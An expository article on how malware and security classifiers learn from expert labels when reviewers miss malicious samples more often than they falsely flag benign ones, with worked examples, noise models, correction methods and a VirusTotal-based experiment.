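# Training classifiers on expert labels when reviewers miss malicious samples more often than they flag benign ones

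## Two error rates for one reviewer

Malware scanners, spam filters and intrusion alarms all classify samples (files, messages or network events) as malicious or benign. Developers often build them by supervised learning, in which they collect past samples, label each one, and have an algorithm search for a function that reproduces the labels. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026), a survey of the theory, describes the standard form of this search, which picks the candidate function that disagrees with the labels least often. The algorithm has access only to a sample's label, not to the truth about it. Diochnos therefore distinguishes a function's *risk*, which is how often it differs from the truth, from its *disagreement rate*, which is how often it differs from labels that may be wrong.

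Good labels are easy to get for some tasks, since anyone who can read can label text. Malware (malicious software) is technical and deceptive, so judging it takes an expert, as Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) point out in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which reliable labels for malware and network attacks typically do not exist, so researchers rely on outside sources that are not always consistent. Experts also get labels wrong, and Frénay and Kabán (2014) list several causes in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, including missing information, plain mistakes, and questions on which competent people differ.

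Security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's alerts, produce labels as a by-product of daily work. *CORTEX* (2025) describes alert-sorting systems that learn from analysts' earlier decisions, and *REFINE* (2026) takes its labels directly from whether an analyst escalated or dismissed an alert. Those verdicts may not be firm. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study at a university's centre, compared a language-model assistant's verdicts with those of the analysts on 108 tickets. In seven of them, the assistant's draft called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. The researchers attributed one of these disagreements to a clear error by the assistant, but thought the other six tickets could have received either verdict.

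*REFINE* goes further and does not count disagreement between analysts as error, because analysts may work from different contexts and standards. That is defensible if "malicious" means "worth escalating here, today". But an error rate can only be measured against a correct answer, so everything below assumes that each sample has a true class, even if nobody knows it.

### Miss rate and false-flag rate

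A *reviewer* is any person or program whose verdict, malicious or benign, becomes a training label. Programs increasingly fill this role. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) warns that security researchers now use language models as labellers, and that the output can look correct while containing subtle flaws. The *detector* is the classifier that developers train on the reviewer's labels. Three numbers describe the situation before training starts.

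- The miss rate, m, is the share of truly malicious samples that the reviewer labels benign. Its complement, 1 − m, is the reviewer's true positive rate, or sensitivity.
- The false-flag rate, f, is the share of truly benign samples that the reviewer labels malicious. Its complement, 1 − f, is the reviewer's specificity.
- The base rate is the share of all samples that are truly malicious. It belongs to the pool of samples and has nothing to do with the reviewer's skill.

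The detector has its own true positive and false positive rates, which are easy to confuse with the reviewer's. Miller and colleagues, for instance, discuss a detector that runs at a 1% false positive rate after being trained on labels from a reviewer with a 5% false positive rate. Both figures are correct, because the detector's rate measures its errors on new files and the reviewer's measures errors in the training labels.

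Measuring m and f requires a better verdict than the reviewer's. This is usually called a *gold label*, the best available verdict on a sample, which stands in for the truth. Sometimes the gold label is very good. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) replays recorded logs in which the attack events are annotated, and matches each alert to those events. In other cases the gold label is only a later or more careful opinion, and its mistakes affect the measured rates. If a well-hidden malicious file is labeled benign by both the reviewer and the gold label, the reviewer's verdict counts as correct, and the measured m comes out too low.

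The miss rate m is likely to be larger than f because people who write malicious software want it to pass for something else, and some work hard to disguise it. The makers of a text editor have no reason to make it resemble a virus. Disguise therefore makes malicious samples harder to recognize and mostly doesn't affect benign ones, which is why Miller and colleagues gave their simulated reviewers two separate rates. There are exceptions. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) describes how an attacker can plant known malicious byte patterns in a harmless program so that antivirus engines flag it.

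The rarity of malicious samples probably has the same effect. A reviewer who knows that nearly everything in the queue is harmless will tend to label doubtful cases benign. In the university study, the assistant marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from a single signature, which fires on traffic to a tunnelling service. The analysts knew that students on that network routinely set up tunnels, but the assistant had no way to look this up. Closing such alerts is sensible and keeps the total number of mistakes down, but it would also miss the rare tunnel that belongs to an intruder, lowering f and raising m.

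Both arguments give a direction and no size. Miller and colleagues left the comparison of their two-rate model with real reviewers to future work.

### Ten thousand samples

Suppose a reviewer labels 10,000 samples, of which 1,000 are truly malicious, so the base rate is 10%. Let m = 0.20 and f = 0.05, the rates Miller and colleagues gave one of their simulated reviewers. The reviewer misses 20% of the malicious samples, or 200, and catches the other 800. The reviewer also flags 5% of the 9,000 benign samples, or 450, and passes the other 8,550.

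| | Labelled malicious | Labelled benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly malicious | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Truly benign | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

The miss rate m is four times the false-flag rate f, but the reviewer makes more false flags (450) than misses (200) because there are nine times as many benign samples as malicious ones. With N samples and base rate b, the expected number of misses is N × b × m and the expected number of false flags is N × (1 − b) × f. False flags therefore outnumber misses when f is greater than m × b / (1 − b), which is about 0.022 here.

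A more careful reviewer with f = 0.01 flags only 90 benign samples, which reduces the number of samples labeled malicious to 890. The 200 misses now outnumber the false flags, although m is unchanged. The apparent base rate falls from 12.5% with the first reviewer to 8.9% with the second, while the true rate stays at 10%.

As malicious samples become rarer, false flags make up a larger share of the malicious labels. If m stays at 0.20 and f at 0.05 but the base rate falls to 1%, a reviewer of 10,000 samples catches 80 malicious ones and flags 495 benign ones, so 86% of the malicious labels are wrong. Arp and colleagues make a similar point about detectors. On artificial data with one malicious sample for every hundred benign ones, a detector can look excellent on a standard performance curve even though its precision, the share of flagged samples that are malicious, is low.

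That 86% is neither m nor f, and the literature contains both kinds of number. A miss rate measures how often the label is wrong for a given true class. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) instead measures how often the class is wrong for a given label. In the table, 36% of the malicious labels are wrong (450 of 1,250), as are 2.3% of the benign labels (200 of 8,750). The same 650 mistakes therefore give a higher error rate for malicious samples when grouped by true class, and a much higher one for malicious labels when grouped by label. The first rate counts malicious samples labeled benign, while the second counts benign samples labeled malicious. Converting between the two descriptions with Bayes' rule requires the base rate.

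Developers who train a detector on these labels see only the bottom row of the table. The reviewer described here would produce 1,250 malicious labels, but so would a flawless reviewer labeling a pool with a 12.5% base rate, so developers can't tell the two cases apart by counting labels.

### Kinds of label noise

Researchers call wrong labels *label noise* and classify it by what the chance of a wrong label depends on. Four of the kinds in Diochnos's survey matter for reviewers.

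- Uniform noise, which the survey calls random classification noise: every label has the same chance of flipping. Example: a software fault inverts one stored verdict in fifty, whatever the file.
- Class-conditional noise: the chance depends on the true class and on nothing else, so m and f are two constants. Example: the reviewer in the table, who misses any malicious sample with probability 0.20 and flags any benign one with probability 0.05.
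- One-sided noise: only one class suffers errors. Example: an analyst who labels a file malicious only after watching it do damage, so that f = 0 and m is above 0. (Theorists treat this case as learning from positive and unlabelled examples.)
- Instance-dependent noise: the chance also depends on the sample itself. Example: an analyst who spots crude malware at a glance and usually passes a well-disguised copy of a real program.

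Uniform noise is the oldest of the four models. *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, traces it to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988. It fits the running example badly because a uniform rate of 6.5% would also produce 650 wrong labels, but only 65 would be missed malicious samples, compared with 200 in the table. Natarajan and colleagues define the class-conditional model with one flip probability per class, ρ₊₁ (m here) and ρ₋₁ (f here). Diochnos writes these as η₊ and η₋.

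Class-conditional noise is still a simplification because it assigns the same miss rate to every malicious sample. If disguise causes misses, better-disguised samples should have a higher miss rate. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 malicious samples are crude and the reviewer misses 2% of them, while the other 500 are well disguised and the reviewer misses 38%. That gives 10 misses plus 190, so the overall m is still 0.20 and the table is unchanged, but 190 of the 200 misses are now among the well-disguised samples. The survey calls this in-between case *constant-partition* noise, in which a fixed number of regions each have their own rate.

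Massart noise is a common model in which the error rate can vary from sample to sample but stays below some limit under one half. Diochnos motivates it by noting that human experts may find some samples harder to label than others. The limit means that the reviewer does better than a coin toss on every sample, which looks optimistic for the best-disguised malware.

An older set of names for label noise causes some confusion because it is used in two ways. Frénay and Kabán call noise "completely at random" if it is uniform, "at random" if it depends only on the true class, and "not at random" if it also depends on the sample's features. Diochnos uses "at random" for both class-conditional and instance-dependent noise, and reserves "not at random" for errors that an adversary chooses.

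Ordinary malware disguise can be read as instance-dependent noise rather than *poisoning*, which Diochnos treats separately from noise. In poisoning, an attacker has a budget of changes and picks which training examples to corrupt. A malware author who disguises one program doesn't choose among training examples. The disguise may or may not fool the reviewer, and any error arises during labeling.

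### When labels still carry information

Theorists who work with two rates nearly always assume that m + f < 1. This is the same as 1 − m > f, which means that the reviewer flags a larger share of malicious samples than of benign ones. The condition easily holds in the running example, where the reviewer flags 80% of malicious samples and 5% of benign ones.

If m rises to 0.95 while f stays at 0.05, the reviewer flags 5% of each class, or 50 malicious samples and 450 benign ones. One in ten flagged samples is then malicious, the same as in the whole pool, so the reviewer does no better than picking samples at random, and a detector would learn nothing from any number of these labels. If m rises to 0.97, malicious samples are slightly rarer among the flagged samples than in the pool, at 30 in 480, and reversing every label would be better than using them as they are.

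Blanchard and colleagues show what else goes wrong. Without the condition, any account of the data has a twin in which the two classes trade places and the error rates change to match. The labels in the table could come from a reviewer with m = 0.20 and f = 0.05. They could also come from a world in which the 9,000 samples are the malicious ones and the reviewer has m = 0.95 and f = 0.80. The samples and labels are identical in both worlds, so only an assumption can exclude the second. (They state the condition for their own quantities, the shares of wrong labels within each labelled class, but the two versions hold or fail together.)

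They take the condition to mean that, in a certain sense, most labels are correct on average. Plain accuracy is a poor test of this. A reviewer who labels all 10,000 samples benign is right 90% of the time, but m = 1 and f = 0, so the sum is exactly 1 and the labels provide no information. The reviewer in the table is only slightly more accurate, at 93.5%, but provides a great deal of information.

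The condition also does not require each rate to be below one half, as Diochnos notes. A reviewer can meet it with a high miss rate as long as false flags are rare. For example, if a reviewer misses 60% of malicious samples and falsely flags 5% of benign ones, 400 of the 850 samples labeled malicious are in fact malicious, which is nearly half, compared with a tenth of the pool.

For instance-dependent noise, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1 at every point in the data, not just overall. Suppose that among programs that look like a certain installer, the reviewer misses 97% of the malicious ones and flags 5% of the benign ones. The benign programs in this group are then more likely to be labeled malicious than the malicious ones are (5% versus 3%), even if the reviewer's error rates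 over the whole pool are still 0.20 and 0.05.

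## What missed malicious samples do to the trained detector

A detector usually gives each sample a score between 0 and 1 and flags the sample if the score reaches a threshold such as 0.5. If developers train it on enough correct labels, the score approaches the probability that the sample is malicious. If they train it on a reviewer's verdicts instead, the score approaches the probability that the reviewer would label the sample malicious.

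Write η for the true probability that a sample is malicious, given the features the detector uses. A malicious label can arise in two ways. The reviewer catches a malicious sample, with probability (1 − m)η, or flags a benign one, with probability f(1 − η). The sum is

probability of a malicious label = f + (1 − m − f)η.

Natarajan and colleagues derive this for constant error rates. With the running example's m = 0.20 and f = 0.05, the score is 0.05 + 0.75η, so a sample certain to be malicious scores 0.80 and one certain to be benign scores 0.05.

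### How the cut moves

Suppose 100 programs look identical to the detector and 55 of them are malicious, so η = 0.55. Flagging all 100 would produce the fewest mistakes. But the reviewer catches 44 of the 55 malicious programs and wrongly flags about two of the 45 benign ones, so only about 46 programs are labeled malicious. The detector therefore learns a score of 0.46 for the group and, with a cutoff of 0.5, passes every program in it. The learned score is 0.05 + 0.75η, which reaches 0.5 when η = 0.6, so the detector flags only samples that are at least 60% likely to be malicious.

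| m | f | Range of possible scores | η needed to reach a score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.40 | no sample reaches it |

In general, the required η is (0.5 − f) / (1 − m − f). As long as m + f < 1, this is above 0.5 exactly when m is greater than f. Once m passes 0.5, the highest possible score, 1 − m, is below the standard cut of 0.5, so the detector flags nothing. This can happen even when the labels are still informative, as they are with m = 0.60 and f = 0.05.

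None of this depends on the base rate, so label noise can lower the scores of doubtful samples even when it raises the share of samples labeled malicious. The running example's reviewer makes more false flags than misses, and labels 12.5% of the samples malicious when only 10% are. The noise raises scores only where η is below f / (m + f), which is 0.2 here, and lowers them above that, including for the doubtful samples near the cut. The average score still rises because most of the pool is benign and has η below 0.2.

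Counting disagreements with the labels gives the same answer. When reviewers miss 20% of malicious samples (m) and flag 5% of benign ones (f), a detector that passes a malicious sample disagrees with the label 80% of the time, compared with 20% if it flags the sample. Each miss therefore adds 0.6 disagreements on average (1 − 2m), while each false alarm adds 0.9 (1 − 2f). As a result, training penalizes a false alarm one and a half times as much as a miss, even if the developers consider them equally bad.

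Suppose two detectors are tested on the 10,000 samples. The first misses 100 malicious samples and raises 80 false alarms, for 180 mistakes. The second misses 170 and raises 20, for 190. A perfect detector would disagree with the reviewer's 650 wrong labels. The first detector should disagree with about 782 labels and the second with about 770, so training would select the second even though it makes more mistakes. Uniform noise cannot cause this, because every mistake then adds the same number of disagreements. Diochnos shows that uniform noise preserves the expected ordering of candidate functions.

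### Why the ranking can survive

When m + f < 1, the probability of a malicious label increases linearly with η, so a sample that is more likely to be malicious is also more likely to be labeled malicious. Constant error rates therefore compress the scores but preserve their order. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves this for a wider family of label errors that includes class-conditional noise. A team that inspects the 100 highest-scoring files each day would in principle see the same 100 files as it would with correct labels.

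Their experiments on real data support this. They flipped training labels at chosen rates, trained small neural networks, and tested them on correct labels. They measured ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random positive sample scores higher than a random negative one. On Spambase, a collection of emails, the AUC fell from 97.5% with clean labels to 97.3% with m = 0.10 and f = 0, and to 95.1% with m = 0.20 and f = 0.40. The AUC fell more on small data sets and at high noise, as their theory predicts. Each noisy label carries less information, so a detector needs more of them.

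The argument also assumes that the model can fit the squeezed scores, which logistic regression may be too inflexible to do. It passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If the true probabilities follow such a curve, then in the running example the probability of a malicious label follows a flattened curve that runs from 0.05 to 0.80, which no choice of weights can reproduce.

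The fit becomes a compromise, and blatant malicious samples labelled benign have a large influence on it. In logistic regression, the penalty for scoring such a sample 0.999 is 6.9, ten times the penalty for scoring it 0.5. Shrinking the weights reduces these penalties. With several features, the weights may shrink by different proportions, which also changes the ranking. Ahfock and McLachlan (2021), in *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification*, cite work by Michalek and Tripathi (1980) and by Bi and Jeske (2010) showing that logistic regression is not necessarily consistent under constant class-conditional noise, meaning that more data need not lead it to the right answer. A small change to the model removes the mismatch. Menon and colleagues point out that a network with one S-shaped hidden unit, whose output training can rescale and shift, fits the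 flattened curve exactly.

Ahfock and McLachlan study a reviewer who labels a sample malicious with probability η, a case where logistic regression works well. This reviewer's errors cluster where the classes overlap. In their simulation of 500 points, 24% of the labels were wrong, nearly all of them near the class boundary. The labels were still as useful for training as true labels, because features and labels had the same joint distribution in both cases. Labels from several such reviewers can be more useful than one set of true labels, because the share who vote "malicious" gives information about η that a single true label does not.

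For this reviewer, the local miss rate is 1 − η and the local false-flag rate is η, so they sum to exactly 1 at every point. This violates the condition in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, but that condition is sufficient for learning, not necessary. The labels do no harm here because the reviewer's uncertainty matches the true odds. A successful disguise breaks this match.

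### Scoring a detector against the reviewer's labels

Developers often test a detector on labels from the same reviewer who supplied the training labels. In the running example, a perfect detector would flag exactly the 1,000 malicious samples. It would flag 800 of the 1,250 samples the reviewer labelled malicious, so its measured detection rate would be 64%. It would also flag the 200 malicious samples that the reviewer included among the 8,750 labelled benign, so its measured false positive rate would be 2.3%. A detector that copied all of the reviewer's mistakes would have a measured detection rate of 100% and a measured false positive rate of 0%.

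The distortion depends heavily on the base rate. If only 1% of the samples are malicious and the reviewer's error rates stay the same, the perfect detector flags 80 of the 575 samples labelled malicious, so its measured detection rate is 14%.

Let α be the share of malicious labels that are wrong (0.36 in the running example) and β the share of benign labels that are wrong (0.023). Under constant error rates,

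measured detection rate = (1 − α) × true detection rate + α × true false positive rate

measured false positive rate = β × true detection rate + (1 − β) × true false positive rate.

A detector with a true detection rate of 90% and a true false positive rate of 1% would appear to have rates of 58% and 3.0% when measured against the reviewer's labels. About two thirds of its apparent false alarms would be malware that the reviewer missed. Anyone who knows α and β can solve the two equations for the true rates.

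Menon and colleagues give a similar formula for the AUC:

noisy AUC = (1 − α − β) × clean AUC + (α + β) / 2.

The noisy AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random sample labelled malicious above a random sample labelled benign. With probability (1 − α)(1 − β), both labels are right, and the detector ranks them in that order with probability equal to its clean AUC. With probability αβ, both labels are wrong, and it does so with probability one minus its clean AUC. Otherwise, both samples belong to the same class, and either is equally likely to rank higher. In the running example, a perfect detector has a noisy AUC of 0.81, and detectors with clean AUCs of 0.95 and 0.90 have noisy AUCs of 0.78 and 0.75. At a 1% base rate, the perfect detector's noisy AUC falls to 0.57.

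The noisy AUC rises with the clean AUC, so the detector with the best noisy AUC also has the best clean one. The same holds for the balanced error, the average of a detector's miss rate and false positive rate. Menon and colleagues show that, among weighted sums of those two rates, only the balanced error has this straight-line relationship between noisy and clean values under arbitrary α and β. The developer can also minimise it without knowing m or f, by setting the cut at the share of malicious labels, 0.125 here, which corresponds to η = 0.10, the true base rate. Such a low cut suits few teams other than those that consider a miss about nine times as bad as a false alarm.

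A low measured AUC can also mean that the classes overlap too much for any detector to do better. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) estimates the best achievable balanced error and AUC from corrupted soft labels, such as the average of several noisy verdicts on each sample. With k verdicts on each of n samples, its bound on the estimation error is proportional to k^(−1/2) + n^(−1/3). Collecting more samples shrinks only the second term, so the bound stays large if each sample has just two or three verdicts.

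### Corrections for known error rates

The simplest repair is to train on the noisy labels as usual and move the cut. Substituting η = 0.5 into the formula for a malicious label gives

corrected cut = (1 − m + f) / 2.

The right cut is 0.425 for the running example, 0.305 for m = 0.40 and f = 0.01, and 0.225 for m = 0.60 and f = 0.05. It depends only on the difference between m and f, so a developer who overestimates both by 0.05 still gets it right. Recovering η from a score requires both rates, because η = (score − f) / (1 − m − f). In the running example, this turns a score of 0.65 into a probability of 0.8.

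Developers can get the same effect during training by weighting malicious and benign labels differently. Natarajan and colleagues prove that if errors on malicious labels are weighted by (1 + m − f) / 2 and errors on benign labels by (1 − m + f) / 2, the weighted error on noisy labels equals a constant times the true error, plus another constant. Here the weights are 0.575 and 0.425. The result covers established methods such as weighted logistic regression. Developers who do not know m and f can tune the ratio of the weights as a single parameter.

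Giving more weight to malicious labels makes sense because the position of the cut depends on samples that are equally likely to be malicious or benign (η = 0.5). Among those samples, 94% of malicious labels are right, compared with 83% of benign ones. Malicious labels are less reliable across the whole pool, where 36% of them are false, compared with 2.3% of benign labels.

Natarajan and colleagues' other method corrects the penalty, or loss, that the training algorithm charges for each prediction. Let L(malicious) be the ordinary loss if the sample is malicious and L(benign) the loss if it is benign. The corrected losses are:

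- for a sample labelled malicious, [(1 − f) × L(malicious) − m × L(benign)] / (1 − m − f)
- for a sample labelled benign, [(1 − m) × L(benign) − f × L(malicious)] / (1 − m − f)

The corrected losses are chosen so that their average over the reviewer's possible verdicts equals the loss on the true class. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and a correct prediction has a loss of 0, the corrected losses in the running example are as follows.

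| | Labelled malicious | Labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the sample | −0.27 | 1.07 |
| Detector passes the sample | 1.27 | −0.07 |

Over the 10,000 samples, the perfect detector's losses add up to exactly zero, the correct total. The losses of a detector that has memorised every verdict add up to about −917, so it wrongly appears better than the perfect one. The guarantee holds for a detector chosen before anyone sees the labels, and applies to a trained one only if there is enough data to prevent memorisation. The amount of data needed grows as m + f approaches 1, because the corrected losses become larger and vary more.

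Natarajan and colleagues tested both methods on six small benchmark data sets with artificial noise. With m = 0.30 and f = 0.10, the corrected loss reached 84% accuracy on a heart disease data set, where always guessing the larger class would give about 56%. On a breast cancer data set it reached 70%, no better than guessing the larger class. Supplying the wrong noise rates changed accuracy little in most cases, but the true rates in that test were equal, so the result is weaker evidence about reviewers with a large gap between m and f. Their later paper, *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018), extends the approach to other measures of performance.

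*Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) instead weights each training example by how plausible its label is. In the running example, a malicious label on a sample with η = 0.01 gets a weight of 0.17, and a benign label on a sample with η = 0.99 gets 0.05. The weights are never negative, so the method works with any standard loss without making the optimisation harder. But it needs a good estimate of the noisy probability for every sample, and Liu and Tao found that simple probabilistic classifiers did not estimate it well.

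### Reading the error rates off the scores

If nobody has measured m and f, the detector's scores may be enough to estimate them. When both rates are constant, the scores run from f to 1 − m, so the lowest score estimates f, and 1 minus the highest estimates m. In the running example, the scores run from 0.05 to 0.80, which gives f = 0.05 and m = 0.20. The base rate is then (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10, where 0.125 is the share of samples labeled malicious.

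Menon and colleagues give practical advice on each step:

1. Train a flexible model on the noisy labels. A linear logistic model can produce scores close to 0 and 1 whatever the noise rates are, which would make the reviewer look flawless.
2. Choose the model's settings by how well it predicts noisy labels on held-out data. This requires no correct labels.
3. Score a fresh set of samples, which need no labels at all.
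4. Take the 1st and 99th percentiles instead of the minimum and maximum, which are sensitive to outliers.

The last step can give a wrong estimate of m when malicious samples are rare. If only 0.5% of samples are malicious, the 99th percentile probably falls on a benign sample with a score near 0.05, so the estimate of m is near 0.95.

In the experiments, the estimated rates were only mildly biased at low noise and more scattered at high noise, but they were usually accurate enough to set the cut. On Spambase with m = 0.20 and f = 0.40, the error was 10.8% with a cut based on the estimated rates, 10.3% with one based on the true rates, and 6.5% with clean labels.

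The method assumes that some samples are certain to be malicious and others certain to be benign. If even the most suspicious samples are malicious only 88% of the time, and the reviewer has m = 0.10 and f = 0.05, the highest score is again 0.80, and the two situations can produce identical data. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026) give a general construction of this kind in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*. When the assumption fails, the error rates estimated from the highest and lowest scores are too high, so Liu and Tao describe these estimates as upper bounds.

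### Limiting one kind of error

Many teams set a limit on one kind of error and reduce the other as far as possible, instead of minimizing total mistakes. This is called Neyman-Pearson classification. Noisy labels can make the limit far stricter than intended.

If developers allow a false positive rate of 1%, measured on the running example's labels, the detector can flag 87 of the 8,750 samples labelled benign. But 200 of those 8,750 are malicious, and a good detector tends to score them highly. Even a detector that ranks every malicious sample above every benign one would be limited to a true detection rate of 44%.

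A limit on misses has the opposite side effect. Benign samples make up 36% of the samples labelled malicious, so a detector that may pass only 5% of that group has to flag most of the benign samples in it. Under constant rates, it must then flag at least 86% of all benign samples.

*Asymmetric Error Control Under Imperfect Supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2022) studies this second problem and shows that the standard method keeps the true miss rate far below the limit. In one of its examples, 15% of the labels in each class are wrong and the limit is 5%. A threshold that just meets the limit on the noisy labels gives a true miss rate of 0.6% and false alarms on 70% of the other class. With clean labels, a threshold with a 5% miss rate would give false alarms on only 36%.

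Their adjusted algorithm estimates the slack and uses it up:

1. Split the samples labelled malicious into three parts and those labelled benign into two, and train the detector on one part of each.
2. Score the second malicious part and treat each score as a candidate cut. For each candidate, calculate an upper bound on the apparent miss rate that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%.
3. On the remaining parts, find the share of malicious-labelled samples that the detector flags, subtract the share of benign-labelled samples that it flags, and multiply by α / (1 − α − β). The result estimates how far the apparent miss rate exceeds the true one.
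4. Subtract this excess from the upper bound, and choose the highest cut for which the result is within the limit.

The detector with a true detection rate of 90% has an apparent miss rate of 42%. Subtracting the excess of 0.583 × (0.580 − 0.030), or 32 percentage points, gives the true miss rate of 10%.

The algorithm needs values for the noise rates α and β, and Yao and colleagues insist that these should err on the low side. If they are too high, the algorithm subtracts too much and the true miss rate can exceed the limit. Even estimates that are right on average are often too high, so Yao and colleagues ask domain experts for lower bounds on the noise. Zhang and colleagues object that when these bounds are loose, the method does little better than ignoring the noise.

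Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the noise from the data, and allow more than two classes, each with its own limit. To rule out the identical-data problem, they assume that the log ratio of any two classes' densities is a linear function of chosen features. Their algorithm alternates between estimating each sample's true class and refitting a weighted logistic regression. In their simulations and real-data tests, it performed nearly as well as a method given the true classes. The approach requires this assumption about the data's distribution as well as the assumption that error rates depend only on the true class.

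### Plain and disguised samples

Now suppose that 200 of the 1,000 malicious samples are disguised and the reviewer misses all of them, but catches the other 800, which are plain. The average m is still 0.20 and f is still 0.05, so the table of labels is the same as before.

Every training example of the disguised kind has a benign label, so if the detector's features distinguish that kind from everything else, its score goes to 0. Ordinary benign programs score 0.05 because the reviewer occasionally flags one, so the detector rates disguised malware as safer than legitimate software.

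None of the corrections that assume constant error rates changes this. Moving the threshold to 0.425 does not help, because disguised malware scores 0. The corrected loss still favours passing samples that are always labelled benign. Estimating the error rates from the scores is misleading, because plain malware scores 1 and disguised malware scores 0, which gives m = 0 and f = 0 and makes the reviewer appear to make no errors.

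Testing against the reviewer's labels also hides the problem. The table compares a perfect detector with one that has learned to miss the kinds of malicious samples the reviewer misses.

| | Perfect detector | Detector with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| True detection rate | 100% | 80% |
| True AUC | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Measured detection rate | 64% | 64% |
| Measured false positive rate | 2.3% | 0% |
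| Measured AUC | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The detector with the blind spot looks at least as good on every measured metric. With the correct α and β, Yao and colleagues' correction would estimate its miss rate at slightly below zero, when the true rate is 20%. Converting its measured AUC to a clean AUC gives 1.02, which is also impossible. A result too far out of range to be chance is a sign that the error rates are not constant, but only someone who already knows α and β can spot it.

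Less extreme disguises do less damage. If the reviewer misses 38% of a disguised kind, samples that certainly belong to it score 0.62 and the detector still flags them. The detector stops flagging them when the miss rate for that kind passes 50%, and the corrected cutoff of 0.425 raises that limit only to 57.5%.

Error rates that vary between samples don't always change the ranking either. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that the order of samples is preserved under a broad range of such noise. Disguised malware can easily cause noise outside that range. For example, if the reviewer misses 2% of plain malware and 60% of a disguised kind, with f = 0.05 for both, a disguised sample with η = 0.95 scores 0.38, below the 0.52 of a plain-looking sample with η = 0.5.

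Whether the detector repeats the reviewer's mistakes depends heavily on which features it uses. Constant-rate methods require only that the reviewer's errors are unrelated to those features within each class. For example, the reviewer might judge programs by appearance while the detector uses their behaviour when run. If plain and disguised malware behave alike, the detector cannot tell them apart, so it scores both at about 0.80 and flags both. Adding features that reveal the disguise would let it learn to miss disguised malware as the reviewer does. A more flexible model with richer data can therefore do worse here.

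The remaining option is to use better labels to estimate error rates separately for different kinds of sample. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* does this with a small set of expert-checked samples. It models how the reviewer's miss rate and false-flag rate vary with the features, then calculates a corrected threshold for each sample. It relabels only samples whose scores are clearly above or below their thresholds. For the doubtful ones, it either asks an expert or draws new random labels from their estimated probabilities in every round of training.

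This can help with the kind of malicious sample that the reviewer misses 60% of the time, but the theory excludes the kind that the reviewer always misses, where the two local rates add up to 1.05. The checked set also has to contain enough disguised samples, and the experts have to recognise them. Disguised samples make up 2% of the pool in this example, so a random check of 500 samples would include about ten.

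## A malware detector trained with simulated reviewers

The running example's reviewer, with m = 0.20 and f = 0.05, comes from an experiment in which Miller and colleagues trained a malware detector with simulated experts. Their files came from VirusTotal, a website that runs each file through dozens of antivirus engines. VirusTotal supplied a random sample of about 1% of its submissions from January 2012 to June 2014. The sample contained 1.1 million different programs. The detector could use properties of the code, such as its digital signature, and a record of what each program did in a sandbox (an isolated test machine).

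Miller and colleagues built a first detector from the 2012 files and then replayed the next 18 months. For each week, they trained a new detector on the files and labels available by then and tested it on the following week's files.

### Which files reach a reviewer

The sample contained about 1,200 new files a day, and the main experiments allowed an average of 80 reviews a day, or roughly 7% of the files. The system therefore takes most of its training labels from elsewhere. It works through the files in this order:

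1. If the antivirus engines agree that a file is malicious, the system labels it malicious. It does not treat undetected files as benign at this stage, because antivirus companies would rather miss malware than flag a harmless program.
2. The current detector scores the undetected files. Any file that scores above a fixed threshold gets a malicious label without review.
3. The system ranks the remaining files by score and sends the most suspicious ones to the reviewer, as many as the budget allows.
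4. Every file left over gets a benign label.

A more common way to choose files for review is *uncertainty sampling*, which picks the files closest to the detector's boundary between malicious and benign. That makes sense when all the labels come from the reviewer. In this system, unreviewed files are labelled benign, so a review changes a file's label only if the verdict is malicious. The highest-scoring files are the most likely to get that verdict. With 80 reviews a day and a detector false positive rate of 0.1%, plain uncertainty sampling detected 17 percentage points less malware than the full system. The full system also used an antivirus filter and automatic relabelling, so the choice of files accounts for only part of the difference.

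The detector is a logistic regression. Its training penalises errors on benign labels about 33 times as heavily as errors on malicious labels, a setting that Miller and colleagues chose to maximise detection at low false positive rates. They also gave ten times the usual weight to any file that the reviewer called benign. Files in the review queue tend to fall on the malicious side of the detector's boundary, so a benign verdict usually contradicts the detector, and one label of ordinary weight among a million would hardly correct it. They gave malicious verdicts no extra weight because the system worked better without it.

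### A reviewer made from gold labels

Experts could not have reviewed tens of thousands of files for an experiment, so a program simulated the reviewers. It looked up each file's gold label, which came from antivirus scans made at least eight months after the file first appeared. A perfect reviewer always returned the gold label, while an imperfect one returned it with a probability that depended on whether the label was malicious or benign, which is class-conditional noise. Miller and colleagues used different probabilities for the two classes because "malware creators may explicitly design malware to appear benign".

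Few earlier systems offered a basis for comparison. Google had described how it combined human reviewers with machine learning to catch malicious advertisements, but according to Miller and colleagues, the description left out the effect of reviewer errors. Researchers in this field usually call a reviewer an "oracle", and Brad Miller's doctoral thesis, *Scalable Platform for Malicious Content Detection Integrating Machine Learning and Manual Review* (2015), also uses the phrase "human labeling oracle".

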